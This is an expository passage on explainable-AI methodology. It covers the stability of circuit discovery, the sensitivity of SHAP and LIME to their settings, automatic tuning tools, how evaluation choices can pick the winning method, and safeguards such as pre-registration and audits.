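Circuits in language models are less stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, swept the settings of circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one task, the model has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, three combinations of settings gave these circuits:

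| How the method combines effects over prompts | Replacement | Connections in the circuit | Shared with the first circuit | Predictions that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Mean activation | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| Sum | Activation from a swapped prompt | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Median | Activation from a swapped prompt | 10 | 3 | 20% |

The numbers of shared connections are calculated from the overlaps and circuit sizes that Méloux and colleagues report. Changing only the replacement gave a smaller circuit entirely within the first. Switching from the sum to the median gave a mostly different circuit that reproduced the model's predictions about equally well. A few prompts with large effects can dominate a sum, while a median describes a typical prompt, so the two circuits may be answers to different questions.

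Noise probably also contributes. When Méloux and colleagues drew new samples of the same prompts, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.56 over all models and tasks. This index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that a better estimator can substantially reduce this kind of variation. They attribute the variation between rephrased prompts to the tendency of different phrasings to activate different circuits. More samples of one phrasing would not remove that variation.

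### When no setting repairs the conclusion

A sweep can also show that the problem lies outside the settings. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of them treated the explanations as evidence about the world. For example, a study might conclude that a feature makes customers leave when the explanation showed only that the feature raised the model's prediction.

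To test this practice, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets with known relationships. They checked whether explanations of accurate models recovered the direction of each feature's effect and the features' order of importance. Results were often good on average, but some were badly wrong.

They then tried settings other than the defaults. Increasing SHAP's background sample from 500 to 2,000 rows made no significant difference. For LIME, they raised the number of samples from 1,000 to 10,000 and the kernel width from about 2.37 to 10,000, which made the order of importance more accurate but the directions less accurate. Averaging LIME over several seeds had the same mixed effect according to the detailed results in their appendix, although their main text reports an improvement in both.

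The LIME test changed two settings at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. A width of 10,000 also makes the explanation much less local. Still, no setting is likely to fix the problem, because several models can be equally accurate while relying on different features, especially when features are correlated, and a perfect explanation of one model would describe only that model. Wang and colleagues found that the order of importance was more accurate when equally accurate models had similar explanations, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Varying the model is therefore more useful for claims about the world than varying the settings of the explanation method.

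### Reporting a sweep

A report should give the range of each setting, the number of seeds, and the agreement between seeds and between values. It should then go through the claims one by one. Continuing the invented example of the match, with ten LIME runs:

| Claim | Result | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| The flame matters | In the top five in all ten runs | Holds for both replacements |
| The wood matters | In the top five with black, never with mean colour | Depends on the replacement: the wood is nearly uniform, so its mean colour barely changes it |
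| The flame matters more than the matchbox | True in six runs, with no pattern by replacement | Unresolved: needs more samples |

The second claim is still useful, because the user can explain why it holds for only one replacement. Without such an explanation, the report should just say where the claim holds. Méloux and colleagues likewise ask researchers to disclose when a mechanism appears only under certain settings. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the prompts. A threshold chosen for one measure doesn't apply to another. For example, two top-five lists with four items in common share 80% of their items, but their Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67.

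Averaging over seeds is always reasonable when the runs estimate the same quantity, but averaging over settings makes sense only if someone wants to know the combined result. For example, a user with no reason to prefer one reference image to another can average over many, and the result describes the average contrast with that set. In the linear model from the discussion of LIME's replacements, averaging the coefficients for black and white gives exactly those for mid-grey.

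Averaging over kernel widths can be misleading. In the earlier two-feature example, feature 1 had a coefficient of +0.88 at a width of 0.38 and −0.67 at the default. The average is about 0.1, which suggests the feature hardly matters, although it matters at both widths. Plotting the explanations against the setting helps avoid this. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) did something similar for a setting of the model itself, its regularisation strength. The explanations were consistent within each end of the range but differed between the two ends, with a narrow transition between them. An average over such a range would blend the two, so it is better to report one explanation for each end and say where they change.

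Choosing the setting whose results vary least isn't a safe alternative. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP gave much more consistent results when it summarised the background data by a few cluster centres instead of drawing random rows. But on the credit records, 78% to 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those for the full background data by more than the study's reference level. The cluster centres form a different background, so SHAP was consistently computing a slightly different quantity.

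## Scoring settings, tuning them automatically and guarding against a chosen result

A sweep leaves the choice of settings to the user. With automatic tuning, software scores the explanations from many combinations of settings and keeps the best-scoring one. OptiLIME and AutoLIME tune a single setting, LIME's kernel width. More general packages tune several settings and also compare explanation methods.

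Searching for the settings with the highest score is fairly easy, but finding a score worth maximising is much harder. The software can try every combination of settings if there are few (grid search), or use Bayesian optimisation if there are many, as OptiLIME does.

### Three tuning packages

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) introduced AutoXAI, which tunes LIME and Kernel SHAP for tabular data. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit like LIME's. For both methods, AutoXAI chooses how many features to show and how many altered copies of the input to make.

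In their main example, a doctor wants explanations from a neural network that predicts the progression of diabetes. AutoXAI scores each combination on three properties. Robustness, $R$, is high if small changes to a patient's data barely change the explanation. Fidelity, $F$, is high if the attributions accurately predict how the output changes when the software adds noise to the input. Shortness, $S$, is high if the explanation has few features. The software rescales the three scores and combines them using weights that the user chooses, here 1, 2 and 0.5:

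$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R + 2F + 0.5\,S\right) .$$

After 25 rounds of Bayesian optimisation for each method, LIME ranked above Kernel SHAP. These are three of the LIME results:

| Features shown | Altered copies | $R$ | $F$ | $S$ | Total, $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,656 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 8,782 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 5,392 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

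The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Lowering the weight on shortness from 0.5 to 0.45 would put the explanation with three features first, and lowering it to 0.2 would put the one with five first. A doctor is unlikely to have a reason for preferring 0.5 to 0.45. Cugny and colleagues recommend looking at explanations of several lengths before choosing, and warn that a short explanation can hide a bias in the model.

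The number of altered copies is an estimation setting, so it doesn't need this kind of tuning. If a search selects 3,656 copies over a larger number, the difference in scores is probably due to random variation.

*PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers more methods and more kinds of data. The package inspects the model, lists the explanation methods that can run on it, and tunes each one by grid search. By default it maximises ABPC, a score for how faithful an attribution is to the model. In one test, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to detect liver tumours in CT scans and tuned 14 methods to explain it. They then measured how well the attributions matched medical experts' outlines of the liver. Tuning improved the match for most methods, with large gains for LIME and Kernel SHAP. They infer that the division into superpixels is the most important setting for those two.

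This is better evidence than a higher ABPC would be, because the search did not use the outlines. But the test, like any that uses hand-drawn regions, penalises correct explanations that fall outside those regions.

*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) tunes explanations of why a language model matched a social-media post to a claim that fact-checkers had already reviewed. It searches over 11 explanation methods and their settings, such as LIME's number of samples and the amount of noise in gradient-based methods. Its score combines faithfulness to the model with plausibility, which measures agreement with the words that human annotators marked as the reason for the match. The annotators marked these words in 512 pairs of posts and claims.

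Occlusion had the highest average score, 0.819, with 0.963 for faithfulness and 0.675 for plausibility. A gradient-based version of SHAP scored slightly higher on faithfulness (0.967) but lower on plausibility (0.627). Most methods scored above 0.94 on faithfulness, while plausibility ranged from about 0.35 to 0.68, so plausibility largely decided the ranking. If the model matches posts for reasons that people would not give, an explanation that leaves out those reasons can get a higher average than one that shows them.

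The efficient search in o-MEGA found the same best result in 14 trials that an exhaustive search found in 35. But the exhaustive search took only 1.1 hours, so the main difficulty in this case was choosing the score.

### Why one score is not enough

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, conclude that explanations cannot be tuned automatically because no single score measures their overall quality. They studied classifiers that detect disease and damage in photographs of barley grains, and found that no explanation method ranked best on every score they tried.

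Expert annotations did not settle the matter, because it was not always clear which part of a grain to mark. Grains with pink fusarium, a fungal infection, are often discoloured all over, so an annotator might mark the whole grain. If a grain has lost part of its husk, the annotator could mark either the bare area or its edge.

Their objection rules out tuning for overall quality, but not for a specific property. A user who needs explanations that stay the same between runs can reasonably tune for stability, as long as nobody treats a high stability score as evidence that the explanation is correct. The weighted totals of AutoXAI and o-MEGA do not solve the problem, because the user still has to decide how much each property matters.

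Tětková and colleagues also point out that the scores have settings of their own. For example, anyone running a deletion test must choose what replaces the removed pixels, whether to remove the most or the least important ones first, and how to turn the resulting curve into a number.

### When the test and the explanation use the same replacement

The linear model from the discussion of LIME's replacements shows how a deletion score can be circular. It outputs 3.7 for the original image. LIME ranks region A above region B if it replaces hidden regions with black, and B above A if it replaces them with their mean colour. The table gives the model's outputs as a deletion test removes zero, one and two regions. A lower average output is better.

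| Order of removal | Test with black | Average | Test with mean colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first (LIME with black) | 3.7, 1.0, 0 | 1.57 | 3.7, 3.7, 3.3 | 3.57 |
| B first (LIME with mean colour) | 3.7, 2.7, 0 | 2.13 | 3.7, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.43 |

LIME scores better on each test when it uses the same replacement as the test, whether that is black or the mean colour. Software that tuned LIME's replacement on either test would therefore just return the one that test uses.

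Real image classifiers are not linear, but the choice of test still affects which method wins. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the output back through the network one layer at a time. They filled removed regions either with pieces of random training images or with content from an image generator. These were the rankings, best method first:

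| Replacement in the test | Most important regions removed first | Least important regions removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradients | LRP, gradients, integrated gradients |
| Generated content | LRP, gradients, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradients |

Integrated gradients falls from first to last if either the replacement or the order of removal changes, and returns to first if both do.

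Blücher and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to how quickly the classifier loses track of the image when regions disappear at random. If its confidence drops quickly even then, removing the most important regions first can't make it drop much faster, so that test barely separates good attributions from bad ones. Removing the least important regions first works better in this case. If confidence drops slowly, the opposite is true. They therefore use the gap between the two curves, which they call the symmetric relevance gain:

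$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most important first}} ,$$

where AUC is the area under the curve. With this score, the rankings of explanation methods were consistent across 40 ways of removing regions.

This is a clear improvement for comparing methods, but the score still depends on the replacement. In the two-region example, the gap for the ranking that puts A first is +0.57 with black as the replacement and −0.13 with mean colour. No way of combining the curves can show which replacement fits the user's question.

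### Choosing the test to choose the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, examined how far someone could exploit this freedom. They compared LRP, Saliency (plain gradients) and Kernel SHAP on four collections of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and photographs (ImageNet). Their score was the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. On the digits, changing only the replacement for removed pixels changed the winner:

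| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Researchers commonly use both replacements, so neither choice would look suspicious in a paper.

They then searched more widely, but only among 18 combinations of choices common in the literature: three numbers of pixels to remove per step, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and whether to rescale the attributions first. They started from uniform noise without rescaling, with 28 pixels per step for the small images and 224 for the photographs.

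In the first kind of manipulation, they chose the best combination for each method separately. On the digits, LRP's score improved from 25.20 to 7.86 and Saliency's from 20.23 to 6.80. Much of this improvement probably comes from a change of scale. A digit image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 56 takes 14. The scores appear to add up the outputs without dividing by the number of steps. If so, taking fewer steps lowers the score even if the explanation is no better. The numbers could still mislead a reader who compared them with results from another paper.

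The second kind is more serious because every method gets the same test. Wickstrøm and colleagues picked one method to favour and searched for the combination that most improved its score relative to the combined scores of the other two. These methods had the best score in each case:

| Images | Starting settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour Saliency | Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
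| Digits | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| Clothing | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| Chest X-rays | LRP | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
| Photographs | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

Any of the three methods could win on the chest X-rays. On the photographs, Saliency always won, but its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.79 points to 0.45.

The table probably understates how easily the winner can change. Across all 18 combinations, Saliency ranked worse than second on average on both the clothing and the photographs, so other methods must have won under some combinations. The search may have missed these because it maximised a difference between scores instead of looking for a change of winner.

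As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. They rank the $M$ methods from 0 (best) to $M-1$ (worst) under every combination, then average each method's ranks and divide by $M$. Over all four collections, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41. Saliency came last on average, although it had ranked first on three of the four collections at the starting settings. The gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP is too small to matter, given standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31.

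Averaging makes it harder to benefit from one convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. Adding several kinds of blur, for example, would help any method that does well with blur. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and that averaging takes a lot of computation. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared. As in any sweep, settings that don't fit the user's question should be left out, even if they are common in the literature.

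### Who gains from the choice

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, considers people who must rely on an explanation someone else has chosen. A bank that explains a refused loan can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that has a random component until it gets a result it likes. None of this requires changing the model or giving a false explanation.

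Rerunning an explanation method can be a very effective way to get a chosen result. If each run independently has a one-in-five chance of leaving out an embarrassing feature, the chance that at least one of ten runs leaves it out is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

One of the three motives they describe is to avoid liability. Some programs for counterfactual explanations let the user list the features that may change. If a bank leaves demographic features off the list, applicants will never learn from an explanation that they would have got the loan if they had belonged to another group.

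Another motive is to promote a belief. An organisation that wants stricter language requirements for immigrants could publish only explanations that attribute successful integration to language skills. The third motive is profit. A rejected job applicant might be told that knowing the programming language Python would have led to an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course next to this explanation.

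These scenarios are hypothetical, but Goethals and colleagues also illustrate how much room there is for selection by running ten counterfactual programs on one refused credit application. Nine found an explanation, and the explanations differed widely in which features they changed. Each was technically correct, so checking whether an explanation is true of the model would not reveal that someone had selected it.

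### Defining the correct answer first

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, argue that the usual scores can reward the wrong explanation even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Their main example is a suppressor variable, which helps a model make predictions although it is unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose the target $y$ and a measurement $x_2$ are independent, and a second measurement is

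$$x_1 = y - x_2 .$$

If $x_1 = y - x_2$, the model $x_1 + x_2$ predicts $y$ perfectly because $x_2$ cancels out. For example, if $y$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 3, $x_1$ is −2 and the output is 1. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to −2, so a deletion test counts $x_2$ as important even though $x_2$ alone gives no information about $y$.

Suppressors can easily occur in medicine. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A model could use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a doctor who saw age highlighted might wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

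Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other methods give suppressors nonzero attributions. They propose that researchers start from what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers would then analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and refine it. They also cite earlier proposals that a feature should be called important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

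That requirement suits questions about the data but not questions about the model, a distinction that also came up with Shapley values. A scientist looking for signs of a disease would call a large attribution for $x_2$ a false positive, while an engineer who wants to know which inputs affect the program would call a zero attribution an error. This disagreement supports the broader case for formal definitions, since software can't tune an explanation to be correct until someone specifies which answer they want.

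### Tuning against planted features

Once researchers have a definition, they can make data in which the correct answer is known. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), for example, built *FunnyBirds*, a collection of artificial images in which they can remove individual parts of an object.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, used planted features to tune explanation methods. They generated 40,000 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in random noise. The shapes determined the correct label, so their pixels served as the correct explanation. In some versions the noise was spatially correlated, which made background pixels act as suppressors.

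They used 90% of the images to train the classifiers, 5% to tune the explanation methods and 5% for the final test. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train a classifier and keep it only if its accuracy on the test images is above 90%.
2. Try 200 combinations of settings for each tunable method on the tuning images. For LIME, the search covered kernel widths from 0.5 to 30. For integrated gradients, it covered 10 to 200 steps and two ways of computing the integral.
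3. Keep the combination with the smallest earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to move the attribution onto the true shapes, counting both how much has to move and how far.
4. Apply those settings to the test images and also compute a second score, the share of attribution that falls outside the shapes.

The second score doesn't penalise an explanation for missing part of a shape, because a classifier may need only part of it. The searches stopped improving after about 100 to 150 trials.

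This tuning gives each method a fair chance, which a comparison at default settings doesn't. It was part of a test of PatternLocal, a new method meant to reduce attributions to suppressors. PatternLocal starts with a local linear model such as LIME's, then replaces each weight with a measure of how closely that feature varies with the linear model's output in nearby training data. It clearly beat the other methods on most of the harder tasks. The main exception was a task with moved and rotated shapes in correlated noise, where two simple edge detectors did as well or better.

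Edge detectors highlight outlines in an image without using the classifier, yet they succeed at finding planted features. This shows that a method can find planted features without explaining anything about the model if the features are easy to see. One safeguard is to run the same test on a classifier with random weights, where a good score would be a warning sign.

### Whether tuned settings carry over

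The ranking of methods changed when Gjølbye and colleagues moved to real brain scans with artificial lesions. Integrated gradients had an average distance of 0.101, better than PatternLocal's 0.166 and LIME's 0.171, but 89% of its attribution still fell outside the lesions.

They then counted only superpixels with an importance above 0.9, and PatternLocal had the smallest distance. They consider this comparison more realistic because users often look only at the most important regions. That may be right, but the cutoff is a setting of the evaluation, and here it determined which method scored best even though the correct answer was known.

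If rankings don't carry over, there is little reason to expect an exact kernel width to. Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the search for each task and noise level, and allowed larger kernel widths for larger images. Tětková and colleagues found that settings from published papers did not work on their barley images. Even models with the same architecture can respond differently if they were trained differently. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 and found that one often still recognised images with many regions replaced by a plain colour, while the other's confidence fell quickly.

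Planted features are more useful for ruling settings out than for confirming them. If LIME can't find an obvious planted mark at a certain patch size, it will probably miss a similar mark in a real image at the same patch size. The test is most relevant when the planted data closely resemble the real case. To explain a classifier for chest X-rays, a researcher could add a small label to some real X-rays, make the diagnosis depend on it, and train a copy of the classifier on them. Settings that reveal the label are reasonable candidates for the original classifier, but they might still fail if it relies on faint textures spread across the lungs instead of a small, sharp mark.

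### Safeguards

Settings that define the question, such as what LIME substitutes for removed parts of the input, should stay out of the automatic search. The software can then choose among values that fit the question equally well, such as slightly different patch sizes.

The user should write down the remaining choices before seeing any explanations. If they don't know the exact values yet, they can write down a selection rule instead, such as "the patch size between 20 and 30 pixels with the best agreement between seeds". The rule should also specify the score's own settings, the number of trials and how to handle ties.

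A second score is a useful check if it rests on different assumptions. Tuning on deletion with black and testing on deletion with dark grey would prove very little. Lindl and colleagues' cropping test is a better check on a deletion score because it needs no replacement colour. If the chosen settings improve the first score but not the second, the improvement may come from a peculiarity of the first.

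The final check also needs cases that played no part in the tuning. Suppose 200 combinations of settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only through independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best score will then be about 0.055 above the true value on average, so the search will seem to have found an improvement. Scoring the chosen combination on new cases removes this bias. These cases must remain unused until the end, because adjusting the settings after a disappointing result turns the final check into another round of tuning.

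Finally, the researcher should publish every combination tried and its scores, along with the ranges that a sweep would report. For a comparison like Wickstrøm and colleagues', this means publishing all 18 results, so readers can see whether the winner depends on one of them.

Publishing a plan doesn't prove that nobody tried other settings privately beforehand. Goethals and colleagues therefore call for independent audits and agreed standards and, in the short term, mandatory disclosure of methods and settings. An auditor of a bank's loan decisions could rerun the declared method on a sample of applications, using the declared settings and random seed, and compare the results with the explanations the applicants received.
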